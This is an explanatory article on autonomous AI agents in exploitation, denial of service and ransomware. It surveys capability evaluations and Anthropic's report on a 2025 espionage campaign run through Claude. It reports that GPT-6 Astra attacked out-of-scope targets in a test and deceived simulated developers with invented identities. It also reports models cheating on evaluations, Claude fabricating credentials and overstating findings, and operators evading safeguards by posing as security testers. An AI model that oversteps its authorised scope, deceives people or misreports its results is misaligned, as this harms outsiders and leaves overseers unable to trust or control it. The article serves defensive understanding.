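# Exploitation, denial of service and ransomware by autonomous AI agents

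## How an attack by an AI agent works, and what the terms mean

A cyberattack is an attempt to read, change or disable a computer system, or the data on it, without the owner's permission. Attackers have automated parts of this work for decades, with programs that scan the internet for vulnerable machines or copy themselves from one computer to the next. Since 2025 some attackers have handed much of the job to AI agents. An AI agent is a language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude) run in a loop with tools, so that it acts, reads the result and chooses its next action. The operator is the person or group that gives the agent its task, access and infrastructure. Some operators intend an attack, but others, including AI companies testing their own models, have found that their agents broke into real systems without being asked to.

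*Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model without tools as passive, meaning that it answers a prompt and then waits for the next one. An agent is the same kind of model with more software around it, which engineers call scaffolding. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) lists an agent's usual parts as memory, document retrieval, tools for browsing or running code, and connections to outside systems, all working in a continuous cycle of planning, acting and reflecting. In an attack, the model writes an instruction, the scaffolding runs it on a computer and returns the output as text, and the model uses that text to write the next instruction. The model may run on its developer's servers, where the developer can watch for misuse and ban the user, or it may be an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can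 download and run without the developer's oversight.

### What an attack can damage

Fennick Veterinary Supplies is an invented company that sells animal medicines to clinics. It has a web shop, a database of customers and orders, an office network and a backup server. Security specialists describe damage to such a company as a loss of confidentiality (only authorised people can read the information), integrity (nobody changes or destroys it without authority) or availability (users can reach it when they need it). *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote for federal agencies, defines these losses respectively as unauthorised disclosure, unauthorised modification or destruction, and disruption of access or use.

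If an intruder copies the clinics' account details, Fennick loses confidentiality. If the intruder alters the recommended dose on a product page, Fennick loses integrity, even though the shop seems to run normally. If the shop goes down and clinics cannot order anaesthetic, Fennick loses availability. None of the definitions refers to a motive. For the same data, the three losses can differ in severity. In one of NIST's examples, a power plant would suffer no harm if its sensor readings were disclosed, but severe harm if they were false or missing.

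Exploitation is a way an attacker can cause these losses, not a separate harm. A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do something they are not permitted to do, and an exploit is a working method or program for using it. *Exploit Public-Facing Application*, an entry in the ATT&CK catalogue of attackers' methods maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, lists software bugs, temporary glitches and misconfigurations among the weaknesses that let intruders in. A zero-day is a vulnerability with no patch available yet. An n-day is a disclosed or patched vulnerability that remains open on some machines. N-days are the more likely danger for a firm like Fennick, which has not installed the fix that the maker of its shop software issued in March.

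An exploit gets the intruder through that gap. Exploitation is usually a means to an end, because what Fennick loses depends on what the intruder does next. Denial of service and ransomware are harms to the victim, so MITRE files both under "impact", the part of its catalogue for manipulating, interrupting or destroying systems and data. But some exploits simply crash the program they strike, and MITRE counts these as a form of denial of service.

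Denial of service means making a system unavailable to its users, usually by exhausting its capacity. An attacker could fill Fennick's internet connection with traffic, or run the slowest search on its website so often that the server stalls. Neither method requires breaking into the network. The attack is "distributed" when many machines take part, often a botnet, a set of compromised machines under common control.

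Ransomware is software that makes data unusable, usually by encryption, so that the attacker can demand payment. Fennick's staff arrive to find the order database unreadable and a note demanding payment for the key. The main loss is availability, but the attacker has also modified the data without authority. Many attackers first copy the data and threaten to publish it, which adds a loss of confidentiality. Paying does not always recover the data. As MITRE points out, the data stay inaccessible for good if the attacker's program never saved or transmitted the key.

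### The stages of an intrusion

MITRE divides attackers' aims into fifteen "tactics", from gathering information to impact. Six stages are enough to describe most intrusions: finding a target, getting in, gathering credentials, moving to other machines, securing lasting access (persistence), and producing the intended effect. In practice, attackers skip stages and return to earlier ones.

A fixed script can perform every one of them, but it copes badly with the unexpected. According to *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of the field, older security automation mostly executes predefined workflows, and people must update its rules by hand when conditions change. Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, compares a traditional web scanner, which crawls a site and flags whatever matches a known signature, with an agent that picks out the promising parts of the site, writes an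 exploit for them and interprets the results.

A script and an agent would differ from the start in how they find Fennick. A script looking for targets collects the addresses of servers that run a certain version of the shop software. An agent can do that and also read Fennick's job advertisements, learn which database the company uses, and rank it above a hundred similar firms. Either may waste time on a honeypot, a decoy server that defenders set up to attract and record attacks.

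The loop matters most at entry. The exploit fails because Fennick's technicians installed the shop in an unusual way, and the server returns an error message. The script logs a failure and goes on to the next address. The agent reads the message, guesses that the flaw is there but the program is arranged differently, and adjusts its next attempt. It may need five attempts to get in, and it can make them all without human supervision.

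Once inside, an intruder looks for credentials, such as passwords, keys and the digital tokens that programs use to identify themselves. A script checks the places on its list, while an agent can read an untidy configuration file and work out that a password labelled for a forgotten reporting tool probably opens the order database as well. The intruder then tries to reach other machines, which specialists call lateral movement. An agent can combine its guess about the password with what it has learned about the network and go for the backup server first. It can also test whether its access will survive a restart, and look for another way to stay in the network if it won't. At the last stage, it can tell real orders from test data and write a ransom note that quotes Fennick's turnover.

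Agents also fail in ways that scripts do not. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) identifies planning errors and loss of context as the main failures of offensive agents. An agent may pursue an attack that has no chance of working, or lose track of something it found an hour earlier.

Attackers have used AI more at some stages than at others. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 574 (69%) had used Claude to develop tools, mostly malware, and only 54 (6.5%) had used it for lateral movement. In the second half of the year, tool development fell by 12%, while the discovery of user accounts on a victim's systems, which implies that the attacker is already inside, rose by 8.9%. The figures come from Anthropic and cover only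 its own service. The company selected accounts on which it had enough detail, and the sample cannot include attackers it failed to notice or those who run open-weight models.

The counts are also limited because they record the stages at which a model took part, but much less about who was deciding what to do. Guru and colleagues complained in June 2026 that ATT&CK had no code for an AI's choice to change course in the middle of an attack. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists new AI-enabled techniques in the October release, which keeps the fifteen tactics.

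### Who decided what

The meaning of "autonomous" varies, partly because vendors like to use the word. Mayoral-Vilches, a roboticist, objects that companies sell automated tools as autonomous ones. His main example is XBOW, an AI penetration tester, which is a system that attacks computers with permission to find their flaws. XBOW reached the top of a leaderboard on HackerOne, a platform for reporting vulnerabilities. Its makers said that it required no human input, but their security team reviewed its findings before submitting them. Mayoral-Vilches does not consider a system fully autonomous if a person can veto it at any point.

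That is a sensible test for a product which a customer might leave unattended, but it transfers badly to crime. XBOW's staff reviewed the reports in order to comply with HackerOne's policy on automated tools. An attacker has no such policy to meet, and a false alarm costs him a few wasted minutes. The review therefore says little about how far an agent like XBOW could get if its operator simply let it run. (Mayoral-Vilches also develops a tool of his own, CAI, which he places one level below full autonomy.)

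A reader learns very little from being told only that an attack reached Level 3 autonomy, because the definition of Level 3 varies between papers. On Mayoral-Vilches's scale, a Level 3 system runs whole attack sequences in well-defined situations and leaves unusual cases to a person. For Lazer and colleagues, a Level 3 system plans, acts and reflects with little oversight. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, use the term for an agent that plans and does the work while consulting its user for feedback. *A Survey on Agentic Security* classifies 39 of 47 offensive systems as "Level 3" and reports that such systems largely run without human approval.

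Feng and colleagues usefully define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. Autonomy is separate from skill, so a very capable agent has low autonomy if it must ask before each action, and an agent whose only tool is a calculator can still run unsupervised. A report that an attack was autonomous is therefore not evidence that it was skilled.

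A simple scale of autonomy is enough for most purposes. At the bottom, the AI advises and a person carries out the attack. In the middle, the AI acts only with a person's approval. At the top, it acts alone. One attack can sit at different points on the scale at different stages. For example, Sophos' *A double-edged bleeding edge*, a security company's guide to AI threats, describes an operator who breaks in by hand and leaves the rest to an agent. It is more informative to ask who made the choice at each stage, as the table does for four imaginary attacks on Fennick.

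| | AI advises | AI acts with approval | AI acts alone | Unintended intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose Fennick? | Operator | Operator | Agent, from hundreds of shops with the same flaw | Agent; the operator had named a practice target |
| Who supplied the way in? | Operator, with a stolen password | Operator, with a stolen password | Agent, through the unpatched shop | Agent, through the unpatched shop |
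| Who took each action? | Operator | Agent, after the operator's consent | Agent | Agent |
| Who decided to do damage? | Operator | Operator | Operator in general, agent in detail | Nobody asked for any |

Even in the column where the AI acts alone, a person wanted money, rented the servers and started the agent. The same questions apply to JadePuffer, a database extortion that an AI agent carried out.

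In technical attribution, investigators use evidence such as logs and recovered code to work out what carried out an attack and who directed it. Legal responsibility concerns who must answer for the attack under criminal, civil or international law, and courts may consider carelessness as well as intent when deciding it.

### Attacks that nobody ordered, and attacks on AI

A directed attack is one that an operator wanted, however much of it an agent carried out. In an unintended intrusion, an agent gains unauthorised access to a real system without its operator having asked it to. Suppose a laboratory sets an agent to obtain a file from a mock company, but the mock network is connected to the internet by mistake. The agent finds Fennick's server, treats it as part of the exercise and copies the customer database. Although the laboratory wanted only a test, Fennick has suffered an unauthorised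 disclosure and must tell its clinics. Something similar happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Some cases are harder to classify. A thief may order an agent to copy Fennick's customer list, and the agent may crash the shop while trying to reach the data. This is still a directed attack because the operator wanted an attack, even though no person chose the outage.

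Risk formulas that assume a malicious attacker handle accidents poorly. The traditional formula multiplies threat, vulnerability and impact, so the risk is zero if any of them is zero. Guru and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a novice who, while experimenting with a coding agent, accidentally produces a working exploit that can spread from machine to machine. The novice intends no harm, so the formula gives a risk of zero even though the exploit works. The score they propose instead adds the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution, and the observed or potential impact, so the last two still count when the first is zero. They acknowledge a drawback of adding, which is that the sum shows how worrying a case is but does not predict whether an attack would succeed.

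Attacks on AI systems are a separate field from attacks by AI agents. In 2025 researchers disclosed EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft's Copilot assistant. As Chhabra and colleagues describe it, an email containing carefully worded instructions could make Copilot send out sensitive data without any action by the user. If somebody did this to an assistant at Fennick, the company would lose confidentiality just as it does when an agent breaks in, but the AI involved would be Fennick's own, and the attacker might not use any. Sophos separates the two kinds of attack because they call for different defences and because counting them together makes the statistics useless. It gives the example of a reported 300% rise in AI-related incidents, which means nothing if the total includes both a phishing email written by a chatbot and a coding agent that installed a compromised software package by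 mistake.

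## Tests of how well AI agents find and exploit vulnerabilities

Early research on AI agents as attackers mostly used practice websites and puzzle competitions. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), Fang, Bindu and colleagues tested an agent on real software instead. They collected 15 n-day (also called "one-day") vulnerabilities in website software, server tools and Python packages, and rebuilt the flawed programs on isolated machines to prevent harm. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a web browser, a terminal and the published description of each flaw. The scaffolding was only 91 lines of code.

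The agent exploited 13 of the 15 vulnerabilities (87%) in at least one of five attempts. On a single attempt, it succeeded 40% of the time. GPT-3.5 and eight open-weight models exploited none. Two widely used scanning tools also exploited none, but the comparison is a little unfair because they cannot examine some of the programs at all.

When Fang and colleagues then withheld the descriptions, the agent's success rate fell to 7%, or one of 15 vulnerabilities. It correctly identified five of the vulnerabilities but could exploit only one of them, so the descriptions had evidently helped it exploit vulnerabilities as well as find them.

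The agent's success owes little to descriptions of the flaws in GPT-4's training data, since 11 of the 15 flaws became public after that data ended and the agent exploited nine of those 11. The small size of the set is a bigger problem, because one more failure would have lowered the success rate by almost seven percentage points. The researchers could also include only open-source programs that they managed to rebuild. They put the cost of a successful exploit at $8.80 for the agent and $25 for a human expert, but they based the human figure on an assumed half hour of work at $50 an hour.

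### A simulated company network

To test the later stages of an intrusion as well, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. The best known, The Last Ones, imitates a company's internal network. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), it has 32 steps grouped into nine milestones, and the agent's goal is to steal sensitive data from a protected database. The agent has to explore the network, exploit flaws, steal credentials, move between machines and take apart an unfamiliar program to learn how it works. It has standard attack software and can use up to 100 million tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes.

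AISI estimates that the whole attack would take a human 20 hours. It reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, averaged 22 steps and was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts.

AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts, according to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported an earlier AISI result of 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. With so few attempts, the gap between three and six successes could be due to chance. But the newer Mythos Preview also completed AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which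 the first version never did. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes Cooling Tower as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

Both ranges are easier to attack than a well-run company network. The agent starts with access to the network, and nobody is watching for it. The ranges also lack defensive software that real companies often have, and the agent is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview can attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once it has access, and could not say how the model would fare against well-defended systems.

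### The arithmetic of long attacks

Long attacks are hard because the chance of failure grows with each step. If an agent must complete 32 steps in order and has a 70% chance of succeeding at each one, its chance of finishing is 0.7³², or about 1 in 90,000.

Now suppose the agent can try each step up to three times. It fails a step only if all three tries fail, which happens 2.7% of the time (0.3³). Each step now succeeds 97.3% of the time, so the whole attack succeeds about 42% of the time (0.973³²).

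| Chance of success on each try | Whole attack, one try per step | Whole attack, up to three tries per step |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.001% | 42% |
| 80% | 0.08% | 77% |
| 90% | 3.4% | 97% |
| 95% | 19% | 99.6% |
| 98% | 52% | over 99.9% |

Small gains at each step therefore produce large gains overall. If Mythos Preview's results followed this formula, raising its success rate per step from 96.3% to 98.4% would double the number of attacks it completed, from 3 in 10 to 6 in 10.

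The formula assumes that every try is independent, but an agent that misreads an error message is likely to misread it again. An agent that always completes 22 of the 32 steps and always fails the other ten has an average success rate per step of close to 70%, but it will never finish, however often it tries. Fang and colleagues' agent had a mild form of this problem. Five independent tries at 40% each would succeed at least once 92% of the time, but the agent reached 87% because it failed on two vulnerabilities every time. In one case, it could not use the website's menus.

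Dependence between steps can also help the attacker. An agent might understand the network in seven runs out of ten and complete every step in those runs, but complete none in the other three. Each step again succeeds 70% of the time, and so does the whole attack. Agents with the same average success rate per step could therefore finish the attack usually or never, so AISI has to run the whole chain instead of testing the steps separately.

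The formula also leaves out any penalty for failed attempts. The Last Ones has no such penalty apart from the cost of the tokens, but in a defended network each failed attempt gives somebody a chance to notice the agent. If defenders had a 5% chance of detecting and stopping the agent at each step, even an agent that made no mistakes would reach the end only 19% of the time.

### How fast the agents are improving

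AISI also has a suite of shorter tasks, each of which tests a single skill, such as exploiting a website. It measures a task's length by the time a human expert would need, and calculates the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the figure for the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

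AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take a human eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, so the suite can no longer measure the strongest models properly. The trend does not depend on any single model, since leaving any one out moves the February estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time, but this understates what the newer ones can do.

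In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all its cyber evaluations. A completed task is therefore weak evidence of skill until someone has read the record of how the agent completed it.

### A hardened range

AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. But on 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed attempts, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

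Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the corporate, administrative and research parts of the network have separate account management systems, internal traffic is encrypted, and software monitors individual machines for attacks. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no attack route planted by its designers. AISI told the agents to take administrative control of the research systems and left the method to them. They formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

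The result is stronger evidence than The Last Ones, but the test conditions were still some way from those of a real break-in. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. No security team was watching, one standard Windows protection was off for technical reasons, and the network had no cloud services or real users. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a configuration mistake also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though it gave them no login credentials. AISI plans to correct this in the next version and to test agents from both outside and inside the network.

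Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), called the result a significant step up. But according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he warned that it does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. He also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. The range had no defenders, which is less reassuring for a small firm like Fennick, which has no security team, than for a bank.

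### What Mythos Preview found in real software

Ranges contain software set up for testing, but Anthropic makes a larger claim for Mythos Preview. New Zealand's NCSC summarises the claim as being that the model can identify zero-day vulnerabilities in code and turn them into fully working exploits. When Anthropic announced the model, it said the model had found thousands of vulnerabilities, but it published few details that would let outsiders check the total.

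Outsiders have confirmed that Mythos Preview can find and exploit vulnerabilities, but they have done less to confirm how many it has found. AISI found that the model could discover and exploit flaws on its test systems, but those tests don't measure how many flaws it found in other people's software. Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To "Get Ahead" Of Threats* mentions researchers who used the model to exploit Apple's main security features. Apple's software is real and well protected, but that success is little evidence for thousands of other vulnerabilities. Confirming a vulnerability properly requires the program's maintainers to reproduce it and decide whether it matters. This takes time for each report, so a large total is hard to verify quickly even if it is correct.

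Better documented finds come from university researchers using less specialised models. Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues (2026), in *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*, used Claude Opus 4.6 to look for flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. They found about 200 distinct crashes. More than 20 of the underlying bugs have numbers in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and the researchers are still reporting the rest. The CVE count is the safer figure to quote, because a crash is not necessarily a security flaw. One bug, which earned the team a $10,000 prize in a Google competition, had gone undetected for over four years despite continuous automated testing and several rounds of human review.

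Exploiting that bug was harder than finding it. The agent spent two days failing to get past one of the kernel's protections before a human expert found a way around it. The agent then completed most of the remaining work with some further advice. Bajaj and colleagues conclude that complex flaws in a hardened kernel still require human expertise at critical steps. However, their evidence comes from Opus 4.6, which did worse than Mythos Preview on The Last Ones. This evidence makes Anthropic's claim about finding vulnerabilities more plausible, but does not show how much help Mythos Preview needs to exploit them.

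### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ties the company's precautions to what a model can do. A model reaches the High level in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example, by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that are useful in practice.

OpenAI explained in August 2026 that a model reaches the Critical level if it can find and build working zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. A model also reaches that level if, given only a broad goal, it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish. OpenAI had placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High. It said it could not rule out Critical for GPT-6 Astra, and placed the model at that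 level on 1 September.

Part of the evidence was an internal test called ExploitBench, which contains 20 high-severity vulnerabilities. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra did better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and that during the test Astra discovered two zero-days and used them in an exploit. OpenAI was still reporting the two flaws to the software's maintainers at the time, so the public had only OpenAI's account of them. Finding two zero-days also falls far short of producing exploits in "many" critical systems.

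The security company Irregular also tested Astra, and its findings only partly fit the Critical label. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model consistently found and exploited serious vulnerabilities in a range of targets, but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. Astra scored 100% on Irregular's short network-attack tasks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored 52% on evasion, which a real intruder needs if defenders are watching, compared with 51% for the older model.

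Zero Energy later strengthened the case for the classification. The agents received only a broad goal and devised new techniques to reach it, which closely matches OpenAI's second route to Critical. AISI's researchers said their findings supported the Critical level for both Astra models, according to News' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026). One can reasonably object that a network without defenders is not really hardened, but a company that waited for a successful attack on a defended network would be applying its precautions late.

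The level describes what a model can do without its safeguards, which is more than an ordinary customer gets. OpenAI says Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Attacks on targets outside the test

In September 2026, AISI published a test of whether OpenAI's models leave other people's systems alone while doing a legitimate task. Agents also need to do this, in addition to refusing criminals' requests.

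The test concerned supply-chain attacks, in which the attacker tampers with software that victims later install themselves. AISI switched off the classifiers, separate programs that normally block this kind of activity, and gave each model a security exercise in a simulated environment with no internet connection. According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, the model also received a summary of earlier failed attempts at the exercise. It could give up or look for a workaround through software outside the agreed scope.

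GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested supply-chain attack on an out-of-scope target in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). In some runs, Astra invented identities to deceive the simulated developers of a program and used fake accounts to argue against correct security reviews. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

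Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. It received an automatic reply to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. An operator who leaves an agent unattended with a similar automatic reply might get the same result.

OpenAI had reported that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. OpenAI's evaluations included a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, while AISI put the models in a situation where the permitted routes had already failed. Both findings can be true, because a model could behave better in everyday work but worse in that situation.

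AISI's percentages also reflect both willingness and skill, because a run counts only if the agent completes the attack. GPT-5.5's rate of zero might therefore be due to restraint, lack of skill or both. Astra's higher rate does not prove that it is more inclined to attack, although the harm to an outsider whose software it altered would be much the same either way.

AISI considers the test's main weakness to be that the models may have realised they were in a simulation and behaved differently. It still thinks it possible that Astra would attempt the same thing outside one. An incident AISI has disclosed supports this concern. During one of its routine cyber evaluations, agents took sustained action against real people and organisations without authorisation. AISI later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack in that incident.

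### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

The skills these tests measure are as useful for repairing software as for attacking it. Paul Chichester, an official at the UK's NCSC, told Expert Insights that AI is finding vulnerabilities before adversaries do, including some in government systems that would otherwise have taken weeks or months to find.

Defenders have advantages over attackers. They can give an agent the full source code and the time to study it. Unlike attackers, they don't have to build a working exploit once they have found a flaw. A single fix can protect everyone who installs it. An expert and an agent took days to exploit the four-year-old Linux bug that Bajaj and colleagues found, but the fix changed one line of code.

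A patch protects only those who install it, and publishing it shows attackers where the flaw was. Fang and colleagues' experiment suggests how much such information helps: GPT-4 exploited 87% of the vulnerabilities when given a description and 7% without one. Newer models depend less on this help but can still use it, and criminals have already begun to use exploits developed with AI. Fennick's supplier was right to issue a fix in March, but the fix mainly helps the attacker until Fennick installs it.

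UK officials expect attackers to benefit from AI first. NI Cyber Security Centre's *How Frontier AI Is Changing Cybersecurity* says that AI is making it easier and faster to find and exploit weaknesses in the near term, but has strong potential to improve defences in the future. Haigh wants organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours rather than days, which would be hard for a company whose only technician has other duties.

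Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that agents change the economics of cybercrime. Skilled labour used to be scarce, so criminals either concentrated on a few valuable targets or sent the same crude attack to everyone. An agent can tailor its attack to each of thousands of targets and needs to succeed against only a few, whereas each company's defenders have to stop every attack. At the $3.52 per attempt that Fang and colleagues paid, an agent that broke into one company in a hundred would cost its operator $352 per break-in.

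Zhuo and colleagues conclude that defenders must build attacking agents, keep them inside audited ranges and use what they learn to train purely defensive ones. They argue that safeguards on commercial models will not be enough, because attackers can run open-weight models and remove the restrictions. Their proposal would help the makers of widely used software, who can find a flaw, fix it and send the update to millions of machines. It would do less for old or neglected programs that have no maintainer to fix the flaws. Such programs are among the targets that Zhuo and colleagues expect cheap agents to bring within reach.

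How long defenders have to prepare depends partly on how soon open-weight models gain such skills. In 2026 AISI found that the leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI expects that during 2027 open-weight models may reach abilities comparable to those it saw on Zero Energy, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*.

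## The 2025 espionage campaign run through Claude

Anthropic found people using Claude against real organisations months before any model completed an attack on AISI's simulated networks. In mid-September 2025 it noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, its agent for writing and running software. Over the next ten days it banned the accounts it identified, warned affected organisations where it thought this appropriate, and worked with the authorities. On 13 November it announced that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it named GTG-1002, had been using Claude Code for espionage.

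The fullest account is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The group targeted roughly 30 organisations in several countries, including technology corporations, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions but gave no exact number and named no victims. Some coverage mistook the number of targets for the number of breaches. For example, CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* opens by claiming that the hackers breached at least 30 organisations.

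### How the operators and Claude divided the work

Before the first attack, people built a software framework that split each attack into small tasks, assigned them to several copies of Claude, tracked the results and moved the attack from one phase to the next. It connected Claude to network scanners, password crackers and other standard tools, most of them open source. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that building the framework was the hardest part of the operation. Once it was built, an operator started an attack by entering a target and clicking a button. The operators got past Claude's safeguards by presenting the work as legitimate security testing.

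The table shows who did what at each stage, according to Anthropic's report and Klein's interview.

| Stage | Claude | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | Almost nothing | Named the organisation and started the framework |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped systems and looked for weaknesses, at several organisations at once | Reviewed the results before Claude went further |
| Getting in | Found a vulnerability, then wrote, tested and used an exploit | Approved the move from testing to exploitation |
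| Credentials and movement | Collected credentials and worked out which systems each one opened | Reviewed the credentials and authorised their use |
| Taking data | Searched databases, sorted the contents by intelligence value and created an account for later access | Decided what to copy out and keep |
| Records | Documented every stage | Apparently passed their access to other teams |

In one example Anthropic gives, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, preparing an exploit, using it and exploring the network behind it, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reading Claude's findings and approving the exploitation. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting the contents of a database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes reviewing the results and approving what to take.

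In a shorter post with the same title, Anthropic estimates that people had to step in at perhaps four to six critical points in each hacking campaign. The full report is inconsistent about one of these points. In one passage, operators authorised the use of stolen credentials to move through a network, while in another they reviewed the credentials but gave permission only for particularly sensitive systems. Under the second account, Claude could have entered many ordinary machines without human approval.

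Claude's autonomy varied during the campaign. It worked alone for hours at a time, then waited for human approval before the steps most likely to cause harm. People had been much more closely involved in an extortion campaign that Anthropic disclosed the previous summer.

### What the 80 to 90% figure measures

Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the "tactical work" independently, and that people contributed 10 to 20% of the total effort. Tactical work means carrying out the attack by scanning systems, testing flaws, trying passwords, and copying and sorting data. The company based the estimate on the operation's pace, the volume of requests and the patterns of activity, but did not explain what it counted as a unit of work.

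The operator's share of the work depends heavily on the unit used to measure it. In Anthropic's first example, the operator contributed between 1% and 14% of the combined working time, depending on which ends of the two ranges we compare. If we count actions instead, an operator who gave five approvals while Claude took 1,000 actions would have contributed 0.5%. Anthropic's figure of 10 to 20% may include other human work, such as setting up each attack, but the company does not say so.

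People made close to 100% of the important decisions. They chose the victim, approved the break-in and decided which data to take, although Claude influenced them through its findings and recommendations. Measuring time or counting actions would not show who made these decisions. Had the group chosen Fennick, Claude might have spent four hours finding the unpatched shop and preparing an exploit, but it would have waited for a person's approval before breaking in.

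The figure lost this qualification as it spread. Anthropic's post says that the group used AI to perform 80 to 90% "of the campaign", which seems to include the planning. Soon afterwards, the Ars Technica headline *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) presented the figure as a degree of autonomy rather than a share of the work.

Anthropic acknowledges that it can see only how people use Claude. If the operators checked a result by hand, consulted another model or met to decide which ministry to attack next, its records would not necessarily show it. It is also unclear whether the estimate includes the work of building the framework, or what the other teams did with the access they received. Any of these omissions would make the human share look smaller than it was.

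The figure is better evidence that the group saved labour. Klein thought the same work would have taken a team of about ten people, and said that the human operator could now "scale themselves fairly dramatically". At its peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic originally reported thousands per second in its post and corrected this the next day. Nobody can type that fast, so people were not directing each action. The pace is weak evidence of the quality of Claude's choices, since a simple scanning script is fast too.

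In *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, James Corera of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute said that people still orchestrated the key elements of the attack, but that it showed how much work hackers can now hand over to AI.

### Invented credentials and overstated success

Claude was an unreliable hacker. Anthropic says Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally fabricated data. It claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work, and it presented publicly available information as a critical discovery. Anthropic does not give figures for how often these errors happened.

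An agent's overstated success is harder to catch than an invented password, which the server rejects. No error message appears when an agent labels a published brochure a trade secret, so someone who knows the subject has to check the document. Without that check, the agent might stop before it has the data it was sent to get, or plan its next steps around access it does not have.

These mistakes also make supervision less useful. An operator who spends two minutes approving an exploit relies heavily on Claude's report of what it found. If the report is wrong, the operator may approve a pointless step. Checking every claim properly would prevent this but use up some of the time the agent was supposed to save. Anthropic concluded that fabrication remained an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

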